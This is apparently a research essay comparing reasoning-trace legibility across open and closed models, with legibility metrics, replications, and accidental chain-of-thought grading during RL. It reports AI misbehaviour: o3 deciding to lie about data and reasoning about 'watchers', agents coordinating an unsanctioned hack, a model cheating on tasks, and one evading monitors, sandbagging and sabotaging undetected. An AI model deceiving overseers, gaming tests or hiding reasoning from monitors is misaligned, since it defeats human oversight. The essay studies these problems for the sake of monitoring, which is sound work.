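The other habit was hesitation. The researcher searched QwQ's traces for phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "hold on", and searched GPT-4o's explanations for words such as "backtrack" and "confusion". Traces with many hesitant phrases were more likely to score as illegible, and GPT-4o was more likely to cite confusion in its explanations. Repetition made no clear difference. These are only associations. Long traces on hard questions probably contain more Chinese, hesitation and real nonsense, so the searches can't show how much each habit contributed to QwQ's score.

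Jose cut QwQ's traces wherever GPT-4o's legibility score reached 6. If GPT-4o gave that score to sensible Chinese or a careful second attempt, the cut removed useful reasoning that a bilingual or patient reader could have followed.

In a comment on Jose's post, the same researcher described another test, in which QwQ received complete traces and had to answer from them. Traces that GPT-4o rated more illegible led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length. Longer traces probably helped more because they contained more work.

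### Testing legibility on weaker models

Another way to measure legibility is to test whether a weaker model can use a trace, instead of asking a judge's opinion. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did this with 84,396 traces from 12 open models on MATH problems, GPQA questions and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

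They took traces that had led to correct answers and split them into sentences. They gave a small model the first three sentences and had it finish the problem, then tried again with the first six, the first nine and so on. The small models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which was built as a reasoning model. The main score, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over the length of the trace:

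transfer utility = (1 / |X|) Σ μ(x)

Here μ(x) is their accuracy after reading the first x% of a trace, and X is a set of evenly spaced points from 2% to 100%. For example, four points with invented accuracies of 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% would give a score of 55%.

A trace that gives away the answer in its first sentence would do very well on this measure, so Roytburg and colleagues added a second one for how evenly the help is spread. It uses the share h(x) of traces for which the small model first succeeds at point x:

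evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|

It is 0 if the small model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if every point is equally likely. The table ranks the 12 models, with 1 for the shortest traces, the least backtracking, and the highest scores on the two measures.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortness | Least backtracking | Transfer utility | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 4 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
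| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| R1 | 70% | 11 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 12 | 4 | 7 |

QwQ backtracked more than any other model, yet its traces helped small models more than the traces of eight other models did. Backtracking can make a trace tedious without making it useless, which is a good reason not to count it as illegibility.

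R1's third place is consistent with the rerun. Roytburg and colleagues ran R1 through Fireworks AI rather than Targon or Novita, and small models would probably have gained much less from its traces if they had contained pages of incoherent text. But the test leaves out traces that led to wrong answers, and it limited each model to 8,192 tokens for its reasoning and answer. Jose found the most illegible text late in traces and on hard questions, where this test would be most likely to miss it.

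Gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12 models and ranked second to last for transfer utility. Its traces were fairly short and the least repetitive, but they seem to have left out steps that a small model needed. The missing steps also made some mistakes harder to catch. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether traces on MATH problems reached the right answer, and scored them with F1, which is 1 for a monitor that catches every wrong trace and raises no false alarms. When the errors were planted, the average F1 was 0.90 for R1's traces and 0.83 for gpt-oss-120b's. When R1 and gpt-oss-120b had made the errors themselves, it was 0.85 and 0.47.

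Longer traces generally had higher transfer utility, but the ranking stayed fairly similar after adjusting for length. On GPQA, transfer utility adjusted for length didn't predict how well weak models could spot errors, probably because those models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the claims. The ranking applies only to small models as readers, since the study didn't include people, who might prefer gpt-oss's brief notes to R1's long monologue.

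### Which claims about R1, R1-Zero and QwQ survive

The evidence does not support the claim that R1 often writes gibberish on hard science questions. Two attempts to reproduce the result failed, and the original traces led to wrong answers more often than those from the reproduction attempts. R1 may still occasionally produce an incoherent passage, as Marjanović and colleagues found when they gave it a very long text.

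It is unclear whether R1-Zero's score of 4.59 is reliable. Neither replication attempt covered the model, and no provider still offers it, so checking the score would mean running the full model on rented hardware. DeepSeek did name poor readability as one of R1-Zero's problems, but that is a much weaker claim than Jose's. The small gap between R1-Zero and R1 in his results can't be used to judge the effect of DeepSeek's rewriting, because the R1 figure is unreliable.

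QwQ's high scores are reproducible with GPT-4o as the judge. They reflect some combination of Chinese, hesitation and real incoherence, and nobody has separated the three. The cutting experiment shows that QwQ needed something in the later part of its traces, but not that it needed the illegible words. The near-zero correlation between legibility and correctness is more reliable because it never depended on R1, but it relies on the same judge. Noise in the judge's scores would push the correlation toward zero and could hide a modest advantage for legible traces.

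After the failed replication, open models give much less support to Jose's broader claim that reinforcement learning makes traces illegible. The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 was central to that claim, but a correctly hosted R1 seems to write about as clearly as one would expect, given how DeepSeek says it edited the training examples. The remaining evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's closed models.

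### Checks for an open-weight trace

Anyone who quotes a strange trace from an open model, or counts words in thousands of traces, can avoid most of these problems with a few checks.

- **Provider.** Choose one company and record its name with every response. OpenRouter can otherwise split a single experiment between several, as it did with Novita and Azure. Repeat any surprising result with another provider or on your own hardware.
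- **Quantization.** Record the number format, but don't treat it as a guarantee. Targon and Novita both listed R1 as fp8 and returned very different text.
- **Temperature.** Use the developer's recommended setting and report it. Jose found that a low temperature reduced illegible text, so a high one can make a model look stranger than it is in normal use.
- **A capability check.** Before studying the traces, compare the model's accuracy with published scores, on tasks that need long reasoning. A few short questions could miss a fault that builds up over thousands of tokens.
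- **More than one judge.** Have at least two models score the traces, and read a sample of the worst ones yourself, with a translation of any foreign text.

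## How open traces compare with the known raw traces of closed models

The public has seen closed models' raw traces mostly as fragments, nearly all chosen to illustrate a point. They still allow a rough comparison of style. Some fragments from OpenAI's o3 are much stranger than the usual prose of R1 or gpt-oss, and researchers disagree about whether o3 is an exception or typical of reinforcement learning.

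### Who picked the fragments, and why

OpenAI published sample traces from o1-preview in September 2024 to "illustrate this leap forward" in reasoning, using problems it called difficult. They read like ordinary worked solutions that mostly use "we", with an occasional "hmm". A company choosing examples for a launch would probably avoid confusing ones, so the samples can't show that o1's other traces were as clear.

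OpenAI later published less flattering fragments in a September 2025 paper about models that secretly work against their instructions. It produced the paper with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. An excerpt from a test in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data contains the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares to notes taken by someone having a stroke in a meeting.

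In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published further excerpts in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog. These come from a version of o3 saved late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for passages in which the model reasons about who might be grading or watching it, which they call metagaming, and shortened them heavily. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

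METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has seen far more raw reasoning than it has published. Its 2025 report on GPT-5 included some excerpts, but Sato, who worked on it, wrote that METR had removed "some longer reasoning trace extracts". METR (2026) says OpenAI provided the raw traces of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR published none of them in its report on the model. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve that report. METR understood that the teams were checking for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response.

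The following month, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One passage from an agent that refused to take part includes "This other agent probably controls the Hugging Face account" and "This is malicious". The passage is in plain English, but it appears in braces and may be a paraphrase.

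When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it let users read the model's thinking. Anthropic said the thinking sounded more detached and less personal than Claude's answers because the company hadn't applied its usual character training to that text. Google also showed Gemini 2.5's reasoning at first. In May 2025, Google switched to summaries, and Anthropic introduced them for the long traces of its Claude 4 models.

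For Claude, at least, the evidence goes beyond selected examples. Jose's legibility study scored traces from six Claude models on the same science questions used for R1, and the traces from all six stayed readable.

### Strange words, and ordinary words with new meanings

Apollo and OpenAI found o3's odd vocabulary by comparing how often each word appears in the traces and in ordinary web text:

ratio = (word's frequency in traces) / (word's frequency in web text)

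The most extreme result reported was for "overshadow", which appeared roughly 60,000 times as often in the traces as on the web. A word would have that ratio if it appeared three times per thousand words in the traces and once per 20 million words on the web. The count rules out the possibility that someone picked a few broken traces out of thousands of normal ones. It doesn't establish what the words do, and in sequences such as "disclaim disclaim" they may do nothing.

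Other words look normal but have acquired special meanings. According to *On Thinkish*, "watchers" apparently refers to human overseers, "fudge" to sabotage, and "cunning" to getting around a constraint. "Illusions" seems to change meaning with the context.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked how o3 used the words "watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "reward" during its reinforcement learning. The model rarely used them early on, but later it used them more often, and they more often referred to something outside the test's scenario. In an invented example, a model filling in a company's safety log writes "watchers may compare entries". The sentence is about the company's own watchers if the scenario includes any; otherwise, the model is probably reasoning about whoever is running the test.

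The name "Redwood" spread in a similar way. METR had noticed GPT-5 correctly concluding that it was being tested but wrongly attributing the test to Redwood Research. In five of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" and seemed to use it for almost anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces by hand to notice these changes, because a word like "scoreboard" doesn't stand out. A legibility judge would probably miss them too. GPT-4o would give "the scoreboard may check this" a good score, even though the sentence would mislead any reader who took "scoreboard" literally. The rerun that found no gibberish in R1's traces therefore doesn't rule out this kind of drift. To detect it in an open model, someone would have to work out what particular words refer to at several stages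 of training.

Odd wording doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. In one of the excerpts, o3 has to give a review board a copy of some private answers. The trace includes "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", which a monitor would easily flag. A comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* notes that o3 scored better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenAI's own comparison of how easily monitors could detect misbehavior from traces, although many people had expected Claude's clean prose to make it easier to monitor.

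### The six features side by side

The table compares the o3 excerpts with what is known about R1 and gpt-oss.

| Feature | o3 before safety training | R1 | gpt-oss samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "We", and "Myself" where English needs "I" | Mostly "I" | "We" and "let's", often no subject |
| Register | Blunt working notes | Chatty | Terse notes |
| Language | English | Almost always English for English prompts | English |
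| Compression | High, with missing articles | Low | High, with missing subjects and articles |
| Words of hesitation | "Maybe", "might" | "Wait", "hmm", "alternatively" | "Possibly", "maybe" |
| Addressee | "They", meaning whoever may be checking | "The user", or nobody | "User" |

The o3 excerpts resemble gpt-oss's traces much more than R1's. One of them, "Hence we must decide what to answer to board", uses "we" and drops an article, as OpenAI's gpt-oss samples do. Another contains the phrase "Myself (analysis channel)", so o3 had apparently learned to sort its output into channels like gpt-oss's.

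The o3 checkpoint uses "myself" as the subject of a sentence, as in "Myself want to pass (complete tasks)", and nothing like it appears in OpenAI's gpt-oss samples. The published o3 text also contains interruptions such as "(makes illusions)" in the middle of an otherwise understandable sentence. R1's occasional mannerisms, such as "Wait, that's not a word", are much closer to speech, and a reader might find them tedious but would understand them.

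Closed models vary in how much they use other languages. Apollo found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the reasoning got stuck in loops. Li and colleagues found almost no language switching in R1, QwQ or R1-Zero on English mathematics problems, so a closed model can mix languages more than those open ones. But Apollo tested GPT-5.3-Codex on different tasks, and QwQ's traces on GPQA contained plenty of Chinese.

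*On Thinkish* describes Claude's and Gemini's traces as largely plain English, and says that legibility improved steadily from o3 through GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The traces of closed models therefore differ from one another at least as much as R1's differ from gpt-oss's, and no single open model could represent them all.

### What graders saw by accident

OpenAI has long argued that developers should not directly optimize reasoning traces, so that the traces remain useful for monitoring. In March 2026, it repeated its commitment to follow this practice for frontier models in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. It later discovered that it had partly broken this commitment by accident.

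OpenAI built a system to scan its earlier training runs and found that some graders, the language models that score responses during reinforcement learning, had been able to read the traces as well as the rest of the response. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In March, OpenAI had reassured readers about the traces of several models, including this one.

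Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Redwood reports that graders could see the traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This percentage is higher than OpenAI's, but the effect wasn't necessarily larger, because a grader that can read a trace may ignore it, and the two companies' graders may have had different instructions.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm, for two reasons. Giving the grader access to the trace didn't measurably change the rewards, and a score for how easily monitors could detect misbehavior from the traces stayed about the same over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got about the same monitorability score, but it didn't repeat this test with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

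Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things.

His main reservation was that a very weak pressure can matter in a very large training run. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowered the reward only for those, the penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in every million. (Redwood's printed figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could still learn to leave the subject out, but OpenAI's comparison of rewards wouldn't detect such a rare effect, and the monitorability score might not change either.

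The accident probably affected trace style less than training on older models' text did. Pronouns and grammar occur in every trace, so OpenAI's checks would have had many chances to detect a strong preference among graders for polished prose. But Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of previous ones. If those outputs include traces, a new model could inherit odd words from an old one even if no grader rewarded them. Redwood also mentions spillover, in which training the final answer changes the trace because the same network writes both.

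In June, METR praised OpenAI for "refraining from training against the chain of thought". GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and some of its bad habits were easy to see. METR saw some benefit in that visibility, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. It warned that a future model with few visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A clean trace from a closed model could therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it has learned to hide its faults, and prose style alone isn't enough to tell which.

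### Harder to monitor is not the same as harder to read

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI had found in March that reasoning models could seldom control how they wrote their traces, but it says Astra can do this better than Sol.

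This doesn't mean that Astra writes like o3. In the overview, OpenAI doesn't describe Astra's grammar or vocabulary and reports no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. A trace could become less useful just because the model leaves something out. For example, a model asked to sabotage a program might change one number and write only "Update the limit to 40 and run the tests." The sentence is legible, but it contains no evidence of the sabotage for a monitor to find.

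OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaved less than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious problems about half as often. Better behavior could explain some of the missing incriminating text, but it can't explain Astra's success in tests where OpenAI asked it to evade its monitors.

Astra may also differ from the open models in its architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so more computation can take place between one written word and the next. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the method further, until the written trace left out most of the reasoning, though they were not necessarily worried that it made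 Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

### When an open trace can stand in for a closed one

How well an open trace can represent a hidden one depends on what the two models have in common and on which feature of style is being compared.

Gpt-oss is the best available guide to the grammar of OpenAI's hidden traces. Its traces and the o3 excerpts share clipped sentences, the use of "we" and an analysis channel, and OpenAI says it used similar reinforcement learning techniques for both models. A researcher designing a monitor for an OpenAI model would do better to practice on gpt-oss than on R1.

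It is much less certain that gpt-oss shares o3's vocabulary. The short samples in OpenAI's documentation don't contain "vantage" or "disclaim", but there are too few of them to show that gpt-oss never uses such words. Anyone could test this by running gpt-oss on several thousand problems and calculating the same frequency ratios that Apollo and OpenAI used for o3. If "overshadow" were heavily overrepresented, gpt-oss would be a better stand-in for o3 than its samples suggest. If not, o3's vocabulary probably came from something in its training that gpt-oss didn't share.

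Two models that get the same reward for right answers may still be trained under very different pressure on their prose. DeepSeek shaped R1's traces, so R1 is a poor guide to how traces turn out when a developer doesn't shape them. R1-Zero is closer to that case, but the o3 checkpoint's training is much less fully documented and may have included example traces.

Traces can differ even between two stages of one model's training. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in 54.9% of the o3 checkpoint's traces and 2.7% of the released model's. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They don't yet know whether the model changed its reasons for behaving well or just stopped writing them down. In another test, which gives the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. An open model that has finished its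 safety training would therefore be a bad substitute for a closed one that hasn't, and models whose traces match on one kind of test might not match on another.

If a developer trained an open model on a closed model's raw traces, the open model would very likely pick up their style, as R1's distilled models picked up R1's. But OpenAI has hidden its raw traces since o1, so anyone copying its models through the public service would mostly have collected summaries and answers. A model trained on summaries would learn the summarizer's style.

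Unlike closed models with hidden traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the early Gemini 2.5 showed reasoning that other developers could copy. But resemblance wouldn't prove copying, since a model would also learn plain English from the web. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning traces, and there is no good public evidence that R1 or QwQ learned its style from a closed model's hidden traces. gpt-oss is a possible exception, because OpenAI owns both gpt-oss and closed models with hidden traces.

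Open models now trail closed models by only months on benchmark scores, so a difference in ability can't explain much of the difference in style. Researchers who have read traces from newer Qwen, Kimi and GLM models report that they are far more readable than o3's, although some of those models are more capable than o3. A model can evidently get better at mathematics without writing phrases like o3's "disclaim disclaim".

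The amount of reinforcement learning could still matter, and small experiments are weak evidence about its effect. Redwood points out that even a tiny fraction of a frontier company's reinforcement learning may be larger than almost all of the training in published studies of how traces change. A habit that doesn't appear after a few thousand steps might appear after many more, and outsiders don't know how many steps companies run because companies treat the number as a trade secret. If Astra's reported architecture becomes common, open models without loops may also stop being a good comparison, even if they score well.

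**Agentic tasks.** Much of what outsiders know about open traces comes from exam questions, while the o3 excerpts come from tests in which the model uses tools, edits files and deals with people who may check its work. These tests can bring up subjects, such as "watchers", that a model has little reason to mention when working out how to seat eight people at a round table.

But some of o3's oddities aren't specific to agents. Its most overrepresented words were more common on GPQA science questions than in the tests for scheming. Metagaming also increased during training on hard engineering tasks unrelated to alignment. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase, because in the log-falsification test the traces stayed about the same length while the share with metagaming rose steadily.

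This is the easiest gap to close, because Apollo and OpenAI have published descriptions of their test scenarios and the instructions they gave the model. Someone could give the same scenarios to gpt-oss, R1 and a recent Kimi model, and compare the words each model uses in its traces for the people checking its work. Until then, we can learn from open traces on exam questions how a closed model might set out a calculation, but very little about how it would write while deciding whether to break a rule.

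### The dispute over whether odd traces are general

In 2026, researchers on the forum LessWrong debated what o3's traces imply for other models. One side thinks their strange writing is mainly an OpenAI trait, caused by specific, avoidable features of the company's training. The other thinks outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to make traces drift away from ordinary English unless developers act to prevent it.

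The argument for drift is that a trace, unlike conversation, has no listener who needs to understand it. If the reward depends only on the answer, a word's meaning can change without training correcting it. *On Thinkish* points out that English changed so much in a thousand years that a modern reader can't follow King Alfred's, even though its speakers had to keep understanding each other.

The best evidence for this view is the o3 checkpoint, because the new meanings of "watchers" and "scoreboard" spread during reinforcement learning, before OpenAI had applied any safety training. DeepSeek's complaint about R1-Zero's readability also supports it, as does the SPAR project, which shows that training can preserve complete nonsense while accuracy holds steady.

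The other side answers that no other company's models produce traces with vocabulary close to o3's. They have read traces from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and others, and found long-winded or abbreviated English that a patient reader can follow. Jose's scores once seemed to contradict this, but a rerun did not reproduce the result for R1.

One of them also examined what seemed to be the beginnings of a private language in DeepSeek V3.2. The model had to work out the order of events named after animals. It shortened the animals' names, and it dropped verbs and spaces as its traces went on. DeepSeek penalized long traces during training, which might suggest that the model had invented a shorthand to save tokens.

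The shorthand saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are single tokens for this model, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two each. One passage took 92 tokens with the shortened names and 89 with the full words. The abbreviations therefore seem more like an imitation of people's hurried notes, where "Dg" does save a pen stroke, than an efficient new code.

A spelling mistake in another model's trace supports the same conclusion. The trace had 也不知到, which is meaningless but sounds identical to 也不知道 ("also don't know"). People often type Chinese by entering the sound and choosing a character, so they can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from text that a person typed this way.

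These examples are persuasive evidence of where the shorthand came from, but weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning encourages it. A length penalty could make a model write in the style of hurried notes more often, because dropping verbs saves tokens overall even if some of the style's abbreviations waste them. Neither example is relevant to words like "watchers", which are ordinary English with a changed meaning.

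The two sides now disagree less about o3's most famous feature, its repeated words. The comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites Schoen, who has seen o3's traces from several stages of training, as saying that the fine-tuning stage of o3's safety training most likely made the traces less legible. That stage used deliberative alignment, as gpt-oss's safety training did. If he is right, "disclaim disclaim" isn't the result of rewarding right answers alone. Supporters of drift now base their case on the earlier changes in meaning.

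If Schoen's explanation is right, it is also unclear why the published gpt-oss traces don't contain those repetitions. Perhaps the examples were different, or o3's earlier training had made it vulnerable. A search of many gpt-oss traces would at least show whether the repetitions are really absent.

Claude is the most disputed case. People who consider o3 an exception cite Claude's readable traces as proof that a strong reasoning model can write normally. Their opponents reply that Anthropic put pressure on those traces. Anthropic has said that it trained directly on the reasoning of some models before Claude 4.5, and that later models learned from earlier models' traces. Graders then accidentally saw the traces of three newer models. On this view, Claude's clear English shows only that such pressure can keep traces readable.

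Critics reply that accidental grading is an odd explanation for good prose, since nobody had told the graders to reward it. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned o3's traces, and that seems to have made them worse. The critics also complain that the theory of drift is becoming impossible to test, because its supporters count illegible traces as evidence for it and take legible ones as a sign that the developer intervened.

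That complaint is fair when nobody knows how a model was trained, which is true of most closed models and many open ones, so their readable traces shouldn't count for much on either side. It is a weaker objection to the o3 study, which compared checkpoints of a single model and found a change. But the study covers only one training run in detail. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that more recent runs also produced more metagaming, but they don't report the same analysis of word meanings for those runs.

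OpenAI's later models also don't add many independent cases. If GPT-5 or its successors were trained on o3's outputs, they could have picked up "illusions" from them, as R1's distilled models picked up "hmm" from R1. The same odd words in several OpenAI models would then be evidence of a single unusual history, passed on through training data.

On the public evidence, o3's extreme vocabulary is an OpenAI trait, not one to expect from every strong reasoning model. There is good evidence from one model for the weaker claim that words can change meaning unnoticed during reinforcement learning, but this hasn't been properly tested in others. OLMo-3 would be a suitable model to start with because its checkpoints are public. The tasks would need to include tools, graders and some form of oversight, so that there is something the model could call a "watcher". If meanings didn't change in several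 such runs, with the traces left unedited, drift would no longer look like the default.
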